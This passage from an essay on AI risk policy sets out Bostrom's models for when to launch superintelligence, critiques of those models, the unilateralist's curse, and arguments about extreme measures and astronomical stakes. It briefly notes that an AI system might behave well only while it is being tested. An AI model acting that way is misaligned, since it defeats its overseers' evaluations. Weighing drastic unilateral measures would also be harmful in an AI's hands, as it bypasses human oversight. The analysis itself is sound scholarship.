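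Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. She may die on the operating table, but the disease will soon kill her if she does nothing, and success would give her many healthy years. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first. Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

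Building superintelligence soon is meant to prevent the deaths of people now alive, even though it means accepting the danger from AI that the other extreme measures are meant to reduce. In his paper, Bostrom uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, and asks which launch date would be best for them.

### The highest risk worth taking for a longer life

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have after a successful launch, and p the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an average of (1 − p) × L1 years, which is more than L0 if

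p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He bases L1 on healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007). The limit on p is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

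In November 2026 Bostrom called a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he has no clinical evidence that people could live so long. The exact figure makes little difference if it is high, since even 400 years would put the limit on acceptable risk at 90 per cent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the present 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

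Bostrom has warned that the model shows only that launching at a 97 per cent risk would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. A sensible person can turn down such a gamble. As Bostrom says, few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even if winning added an extra year.

### How long to wait

In practice developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. The next model assumes that this work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Write P for the risk at a given moment, r for the rate at which it falls, m0 for the yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40), and m1 for the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom's solution amounts to waiting as long as

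r × P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

The left side is how much another year of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. The right side is the chance that a given person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount because the year of waiting is also a year of life.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of work then cuts it by about 5 percentage points, while the delay loses the equivalent of about 1.2 points, so it is worth waiting. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 9.4 years, with the risk at 19 per cent, it equals the loss from waiting. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, the first year's gain would be half a point, and the best choice in the model would be to launch at once, with an even chance of killing everyone. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work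 is soon done. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If it starts at 99 per cent and falls by a hundredth each year, the best wait in the model is about 35 years, with a risk of 69 per cent at launch.

Later versions change how people value the years they might gain. Bostrom's formulas give these results when each row adds an assumption to the one above it, and the risk in the last two columns starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year:

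| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting later years greatly changes the first result. Without discounting, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, they are worth only 1.8 times as much, because most of them are centuries away. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on valuing a year of one's life in the year 3000 as much as next year.

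A better life after launch favours launching sooner, because each year of waiting is spent in the worse life. Once the later life is good enough, what matters is the chance of living to enjoy it, and making it a thousand times better hardly changes the date. In the last row, people are more cautious because the earlier centuries of a long life give them most of what they want from it.

Bostrom is right that the best waits stay fairly short across these versions. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is under three years in all four. The waits are short mainly because of the assumption that people keep dying at today's rate until launch. If medicine cut that rate to a tenth without superintelligence, the wait in the first row would grow from 9.4 years to about 32, and the risk at launch would fall below 2 per cent. (The change is smaller if life after launch would also be better.)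 Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment could justify much longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatment is. Someone who expects it within a few decades has much less reason to hurry.

### Why develop quickly and then pause?

The paper's more elaborate models divide the wait into the years before anyone can build AGI and a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers have to practise on weaker systems until AGI exists, but they can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls fastest at the start of the pause, at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first weeks or months, then 25 per cent for about a year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent, and eventually to 2.

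If work on safety cuts the risk by 70 per cent a year, it removes a third of the risk in four months, whereas at 2 per cent a year the same reduction takes about 20 years. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years, long enough to make the quick gains. It can also be worth reaching AGI sooner, since the years beforehand reduce the risk less than the months just after, and Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of the paper's examples, AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than that.

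One version of the model adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and tests it again each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current chance of killing everyone. The developer does best to launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. But a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Bostrom acknowledges that tests this crude can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Real tests might be worse, since a system might behave well only while researchers were testing it.

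The case for reaching AGI quickly depends on the pause, which is the least secure part of the plan. In these models, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so studying a finished AGI before then is safe. Yudkowsky, who compares such a system to a nuclear core, would expect some of the danger to come during the study. The models also have one decision-maker who chooses both when to reach AGI and when to launch it. Bostrom himself notes that no company is clearly ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. A company that hurried towards AGI would give its rivals a reason to hurry too, and might arrive with no time left to pause. It would then have given up the slower safety work possible before AGI without getting the faster work that the pause was meant to allow.

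### People with more or less to lose

The best launch date varies a great deal even among people now alive. In the first timing model, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, an 80-year-old with eight years left would do best if developers launched immediately, and a 20-year-old with sixty years left if they waited nearly 13 years. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch.

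Many philosophers accept *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the people who are badly off now tend to be those who can't wait. One objection is that old people have already had full lives, so extra years matter more to the young. Bostrom replies that lives seem complete by old age partly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health.

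That is a good answer to the idea that life stops being worth much at 70. But it doesn't show that the poor would get the new treatments, which the models assume will reach everyone. Suppose only a tenth of the survivors received them, and the rest lived for 40 more years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77 per cent would still be acceptable under the simplest model, even though nine people in ten would run that risk and gain nothing.

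### What the models leave out

In Bostrom's comparison, a failed operation kills only the patient, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from being born. The journalist Steven Levy raised this in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about it, but that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about what would be best for people now alive. He had meant to analyse the interests of future generations as well, but explains in a preface to an online copy of the paper that he put this off to keep the text from growing even longer, and that it "might never get done". He has also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it is useful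 to work out what each part implies.

It is reasonable to study one part of the problem at a time, but leaving out future generations changes the answer a great deal. One reader proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Even this small weight on future people would about double the wait in the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and would lower the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6.

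Existing people also want things that a count of healthy years omits. They may want their children to outlive them, or humanity to continue, or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom does consider that people care about one another, but he expects their wishes about timing roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers. That reply covers only care for people who are already alive. He also points out that voters and governments spend very little on humanity's distant future, but someone can save nothing for the year 2500 and still be horrified at the thought that no one will be alive then.

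The reader who proposed the test about giving up a tenth of life expectancy also objected to how the simplest model treats deaths. According to a footnote in the paper, p can stand for the expected share of humanity that superintelligence kills. In the model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore scores the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no one to carry on.

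Bostrom answered that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same. He added that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. Both points seem right, but they also support his critics. If two actions with the same expected results can differ so much morally, expected results alone can't determine whether launching superintelligence is permissible.

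### Does the paper recommend haste?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom is among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and that the paper shocked him. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer objections to the reckless conclusions by saying that they are only what follows from one moral view. Readers may still treat them as advice. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late.

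Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent and think the question mad. A defender could say that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism and won't accept it when everyone may die as a result. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He most fears that powerful people will use it to guide policy, and he names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone it might encourage.

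The paper says its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It doesn't claim that an early launch would be best once future generations count, or that companies should ignore safety, and it treats a short pause just before deployment as potentially very valuable. Bostrom's argument against longer pauses is mostly a list of ways they could go wrong. For example, a pause might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive the work into secret military projects, require a system of enforcement that became totalitarian, or become permanent. He calls these dangers "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a well-designed treaty would do more harm than good.

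Häggström is therefore wrong to call the paper's results policy recommendations, but his worry about how people will use them is fair. The abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a hurried reader may not notice how much that conclusion depends on leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom has conceded that people will plausibly quote the paper without its qualifications. The first half of the harbour slogan is also easier to follow than the second, because companies already have commercial reasons to reach AGI quickly, whereas a company that stopped before deployment would give up money and perhaps its lead.

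## The case for refusing extreme measures

Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI leads him to accept bombing data centres. Bostrom, when he counts only people now alive, can conclude in favour of launching superintelligence while it still has a fair chance of killing everyone. These conclusions can't both be good guides to action, yet intelligent, well-meaning people reached each of them by careful argument. A critic can take this as a reason to refuse both and argue that, even if the danger is real, people should keep to lawful measures that others can check and, if necessary, undo.

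### Why distrust a good argument for a forbidden act?

Yudkowsky himself wrote one of the best defences of this caution. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggested that people run on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries often sincerely believe that they are morally better than the rulers they want to replace, then end up just as corrupt. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who felt righteous about taking power, and then used it for their own benefit, left more descendants, without needing to plan it that way. So a person may feel that everyone would be better off with him in charge whether or not it is true, which makes the feeling weak evidence.

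Feeling justified in breaking a serious moral rule could be weak evidence that breaking it is right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that people have 1,000 opportunities to break such a rule for the greater good, and that only 10 of these would turn out for the best. People recognise 9 of the 10, but they also talk themselves into a fifth of the other 990, or 198. They judge most of the 1,000 cases correctly, but of the 207 times they feel justified, they are right only 9 times, or about 4 per cent.

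Yudkowsky's remedy is to forbid cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". If the rule covered only cases where the benefit merely seemed real, he says, people would answer that in their case it was real.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard the rule against killing an innocent person to save others as sacred. Philosophers imagine a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. He considers it a dodge to reply that no human is ever entitled to that certainty, since life does force similar choices on us. For example, any legal system that convicts the guilty will also jail some innocent people. He claims that humans who obey the prohibition will produce better consequences than humans who decide case by case. He would not impose it on a well-designed AI, which would lack our evolved tendency to be corrupted by power.

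That exemption is little help to a company planning a pivotal act, because people would still decide whether the AI was well designed and what to do with it. Critch objected to AI developers planning to hold the power to carry out such an act, partly because of what the plan would do to the people involved. The argument is most persuasive against measures that would also bring the person taking them power, money or fame. An executive who concludes that the world will be safest if his own company builds superintelligence first should be very suspicious of that conclusion, because he has other reasons to want it to be true. The argument matters much less to a couple choosing an embryo. Yudkowsky can also fairly say that an international treaty would give him no power, although the argument would still apply to the officials who ordered an airstrike under it.

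High stakes don't make anyone's reasoning more reliable. A frightened person has less time to check an argument, and the size of the danger can make a weak argument seem good enough to act on.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no bias would take harmful risks too often if any one of them could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them, but it took only one, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

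Suppose that n people can each take a harmful action, and that each has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them acts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10 per cent, the risk grows quickly:

| People able to act | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

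In a group of ten, an average of nine people judge correctly, but the most optimistic person decides what happens. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

The 65 per cent figure assumes that the ten people make mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes are probably related. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of action would be 10 per cent, the same as for one person. Real cases presumably fall between 10 and 65 per cent, which is still a serious problem for several of the disputed measures. A handful of companies might each be able to launch a superintelligence, and several governments could sabotage a rival's project. In both cases, the least cautious would tend to decide for everyone.

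Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, although this may not produce agreement, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. A person can also assume that she is the most optimistic member of the group and ask what the action is worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and if four can, an estimate at least as large as the typical error.

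Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by obeying existing laws or holding a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

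Voting can work very well in theory. Suppose ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging an action, and at least six must approve it. The chance that they approve a harmful action is about 1 in 7,000. But the result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired them. For example, a vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out everyone who refused to start one because they feared what it might build.

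A veto creates the reverse problem. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65 per cent. The unilateralist's curse therefore counts against letting any one party decide, whether that party wants to launch a superintelligence or to block an agreement not to build one. It is not an argument for doing nothing. If six votes out of ten were enough to ratify, the group would reject a good treaty only about 1 time in 600, but this would help only if the governments that lost the vote accepted the result.

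Another objection is that acting alone seems to have turned out well in the past. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents have often produced progress, but reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have made people too timid in the past.

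It also matters what would have happened if these people had been wrong. If Semmelweis had been mistaken, doctors would have washed their hands for nothing. The post also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov is an odd model for drastic action, since he is famous for choosing not to escalate. People who fear AI can still speak up when most others disagree. One commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which seems about right when a mistake would be irreversible.

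In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions already manage many such problems. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite some doubts about side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three. If so, people should be especially reluctant to act alone on AI, but the ordinary institutions they are supposed to rely on are also weakest there.

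### Whose values and whose emergency?

Most people may never get a vote on extreme measures. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the most influential approach to existential risk depends on values that few people share. They made this criticism from inside the field, as both worked at university institutes that study these risks when they circulated an earlier version in 2021.

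Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three views. *Transhumanism* sees great value in humans becoming something more than human. *Total utilitarianism* holds that we should maximise the total amount of well-being. *Strong longtermism* holds that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the very distant future. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may be true, but object that its supporters could expose everyone to risks that only those supporters consider worth taking. On Bostrom's definition, for example, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological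 progress. Someone who accepts that may take great risks to keep technology advancing, which someone who finds the billion years attractive would refuse to take.

Responding to a danger can also cause harm, which Cremer and Kemp call *response risk*. One of their examples is Bostrom's proposal for constant surveillance in a vulnerable world. They point out that he listed it under "Policy Implications" and that an aspiring autocrat could easily use it.

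Cremer and Kemp's worry draws on the theory of *securitisation*, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a problem threatens a community's survival. If the audience agrees, the problem moves out of ordinary politics, and leaders can claim powers that people would normally refuse them. Leaders could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons.

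Cremer and Kemp add that emergency powers may not work. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the disasters. That is suggestive, but a government that is already coping badly may also be more likely to claim extra powers. The theory of securitisation also can't be used to determine whether a threat is real. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities in minutes, and the powers that presidents gained as a result were still dangerous and hard to take back.

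Researchers on existential risk have replied to parts of this criticism. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the most serious risks and then take time to decide together what future it wants, so that nobody's values have to win now. Cremer and Kemp answer that, apart from extinction, we can't tell which outcomes count as disasters without already knowing what we value. They are right, but they also accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, which is what most AI pessimists worry about.

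Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill also defend concern for the distant future directly. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) fear that longtermism could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today. They quote Ord's reply that neglecting the future "privileges a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". MacAskill asks us to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and consider what we would then want people to do now. These are good reasons to care about future generations, but they don't establish which means of protecting them are acceptable.

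A more effective reply is that people don't have to accept longtermism to fear AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill people alive now, which a total utilitarian and a Catholic can both object to. This answers the charge about unrepresentative values but not the one about response risk, since emergency powers are just as open to abuse when the fear behind them is widely shared.

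Cremer and Kemp are open to some strong measures. They complain that the field dismisses bans and moratoriums too quickly, and they point to the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. They want policies that would expose ordinary citizens to risk to require approval from those citizens and from deliberative assemblies. A ban on superintelligence approved this way would address most of their criticism, but a company's pivotal act would address none of it.

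### Resilience and gradual adaptation

Someone who refuses extreme measures still needs a plan. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually because people had to develop products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They expect AI to transform society gradually too, which would give governments and companies time to find and correct problems.

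They argue that policymakers face a dilemma, because precautions against superintelligence can increase other dangers. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few systems. If one of those systems had a security flaw, criminals could exploit it wherever the system was used. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

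Narayanan and Kapoor don't think multiplying probabilities by outcomes can settle whether extreme measures are justified, because there are no past cases to base estimates of the risk on, and the estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they favour policies that people with very different values can accept, and that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

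The result is a strategy of *resilience*, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would fund research on AI risks, require developers to be more open, protect whistleblowers and set up early warning systems. To prevent a biological attack, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of these policies "no regret". They admit that others, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

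In a follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a government's response extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A treaty that legislatures ratified would still restrict people before any harm had occurred, and it would burden people who wanted a large cluster of chips for something harmless, but it would not bypass the normal lawmaking process.

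Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving their software and paying people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws automatically helped attackers, but they helped defenders more because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the process was painless, and they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended.

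The claim that government restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous AI by only a few months is less convincing. It is based on the fact that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. But the gap is short partly because the leading companies keep showing what is possible and selling access to models that others can learn from. If the leaders stopped, their rivals could catch up with today's best models, but going much further would require large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a copied file. The short gap is therefore a stronger argument against trying to contain existing abilities than against a halt to building new ones.

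Resilience also requires governments to do many unglamorous things well. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government's record on this has been underwhelming, and that emergency action is attractive partly because a president can take it alone. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force them into harsher and less effective measures. So their case for restraint depends on governments doing considerably more than they have so far.

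### What if ordinary measures fail?

Resilience is a sound policy for dangers that a society can survive and learn from, such as a computer worm. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, including people who had kept to ordinary measures.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that there may be no time to adapt. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and argues that the boldest users will determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official software for predicting sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. The AI companies themselves can start using a new model at once, without waiting for a regulator or a cautious hospital board. Progress might therefore be too fast for a legislature even without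 a sudden jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research may tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further observations settled the question. But studying an asteroid doesn't make a collision more likely, whereas AI companies learn what more powerful systems will do largely by building them. Waiting for better evidence is therefore safe only if someone limits what they build in the meantime.

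Distrust of one's own reasoning is also not enough to defeat an argument from extinction. In the example with invented numbers, people who felt justified in breaking a rule were right about 4 per cent of the time. A 4 per cent chance of saving eight billion lives saves 320 million in expectation, far more than would die in most acts of sabotage. A defender of restraint can reply that the other 96 per cent of cases might include wars and tyrannies. She can add that if a 4 per cent chance is enough to justify one frightened person in acting, it is enough for all of them, and the more people who feel entitled to act, the more likely it is that one of them will cause a disaster. These replies are strong, but they don't show that restraint would be safe.

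They do suggest preparing strong measures openly and in advance. Legislatures could agree now on how to inspect data centres, what evidence would justify an emergency shutdown, and when the emergency powers would expire. Officials would then have less need to improvise in a panic, and courts would have some rules to hold them to. But if governments refuse to prepare and the pessimists are right, restraint could lead to everyone's death. Those who would still refuse extreme measures have to accept that possibility, because they think it is more dangerous to let frightened people decide for themselves when the rules no longer apply.

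## How much enormous stakes can justify

People who refuse extreme measures accept some chance that restraint will end in extinction. Defenders of such measures often reply that extinction would be too great a loss for anyone to accept that chance. This reply is the fourth step of the argument from extreme stakes, and if the loss is large enough, it seems to justify almost any harm for a tiny reduction in risk.

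### What a small cut in risk is worth

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because without extinction civilisation might continue for a billion years.

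Bostrom puts figures on this. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10^16 people could live lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If our descendants spread through space and ran minds on computers, he gives a lower bound of 10^52 lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he says, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own numbers multiply out to 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than that.)

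The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone with a person-affecting view rejects the last assumption, as Bostrom does in his timing models for superintelligence. If only the eight billion people alive today count, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 80 lives. The table shows how much a measure that killed 10 million people would have to reduce the risk to save more lives than it took.

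| Who counts | Lives at stake | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 0.125 percentage points |
| Everyone who could live on Earth | 10^16 | 10^−7 percentage points |
| Minds on computers as well | 10^52 | 10^−43 percentage points |

Counting only present people doesn't rule out drastic measures, because an eighth of a percentage point is a small change. But people can at least argue about an effect of that size. Nobody could detect or disprove a change of a ten-millionth of a point, so anyone who relies on the second row could defend a war by claiming a benefit that no evidence could contradict.

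Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that would have followed is also bad. Not all further-loss views lead to Bostrom's figures. Someone might mainly regret that nobody would finish the science earlier generations began, or that the universe might lose its only moral agents. These could be terrible losses, but they aren't measured in a number of lives that can be multiplied by a tiny probability.

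Bostrom's *maxipok* rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb and says it is not absolutely valid, because there are other moral ends. (There may also be moral limits that hold whatever the expected value.) Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that maxipok is mistaken even for people who give the far future overwhelming importance, because many other ways of improving the far future have comparable expected value.

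Some measures that reduce the risk of extinction would also leave the survivors worse off. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and a harsh system of global control would cut it to 18 per cent but make the whole future 5 per cent worse. The expected value of the future would fall from 80 per cent of its full value to 0.82 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. A larger future would increase the benefit and the damage in the same proportion, so it can't make this measure worthwhile.

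### Larger stakes also magnify mistakes

A measure meant to reduce the risk might increase it. Suppose that one has a 60 per cent chance of cutting extinction risk by 2 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 4. The expected change is

0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = +0.4 percentage points

The measure will probably help, but it makes extinction more likely on average. The expected loss is 32 million lives if we count only people alive today, and 40 trillion if 10^16 lives are at stake. So the more valuable the future is, the stronger the reason to oppose the measure.

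The measure lowers expected risk only if its chance of helping is above two-thirds. At 70 per cent, it cuts the risk by 0.2 points. A modest disagreement about how other people will react can therefore decide whether to go ahead, even if everyone agrees about the stakes. High stakes make it more valuable to find out first whether the measure would help. If researchers could learn this in advance, people could act only when it would, and the expected cut in the example would be 1.2 points. A frightened person may think we don't have time to investigate, but in this example acting without investigating is worse than doing nothing.

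The numbers are invented, but the problem is common among the measures people propose. More intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner, and a company's plan to shut down its rivals might make them race. The philosopher David Thorstad gives another example in *High risk, low reward*. Learning to deflect asteroids could protect us from one that would wipe us out, but people might also use the technology for mining or war. Ord and others who worry about extinction think the research would be a bad idea, because those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

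### Could AI safety work increase the danger?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a similar argument about AI safety as a whole. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

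1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

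The paper discusses three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators reject the second premise and want to limit the damage when something fails, as a net does for a climber who falls. Holists object to the focus on the first failure because people may learn from it, or the benefits of AI may outweigh it.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety also takes great precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's ability to protect us grew as fast as the danger it posed, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for catastrophe. Measures to limit damage face the same difficulties, and may make a failure worse by delaying it.

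The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that, without safety work, an early failure kills a million people and frightens everyone into stopping. With safety work, there is no early failure, but there is some chance of a later one that kills all eight billion. Safety work then saves lives in expectation only if that chance is below 1 in 8,000.

But the climbing example relies heavily on the early failure ending the danger. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, whereas AI companies might carry on after a disaster. If they did, withholding safety measures would add a million deaths and leave the later danger in place. Cappelen and colleagues reply to those who hope to learn from failure that the same reasoning applies to each new climb. That would be true if every fall returned the climber to the ground, but after an accident the companies would still have their chips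 and everything they had learned. The example also leaves out the option of persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their argument, and that seems much better than building the same systems with less care.

### Fanaticism

Even a measure that could only help might have a minute chance of making any difference. Someone maximizing expected value would still take it if the prize were large enough. *Fanaticism* is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, and however tiny the chance of a prize, the chance is better if the prize is large enough.

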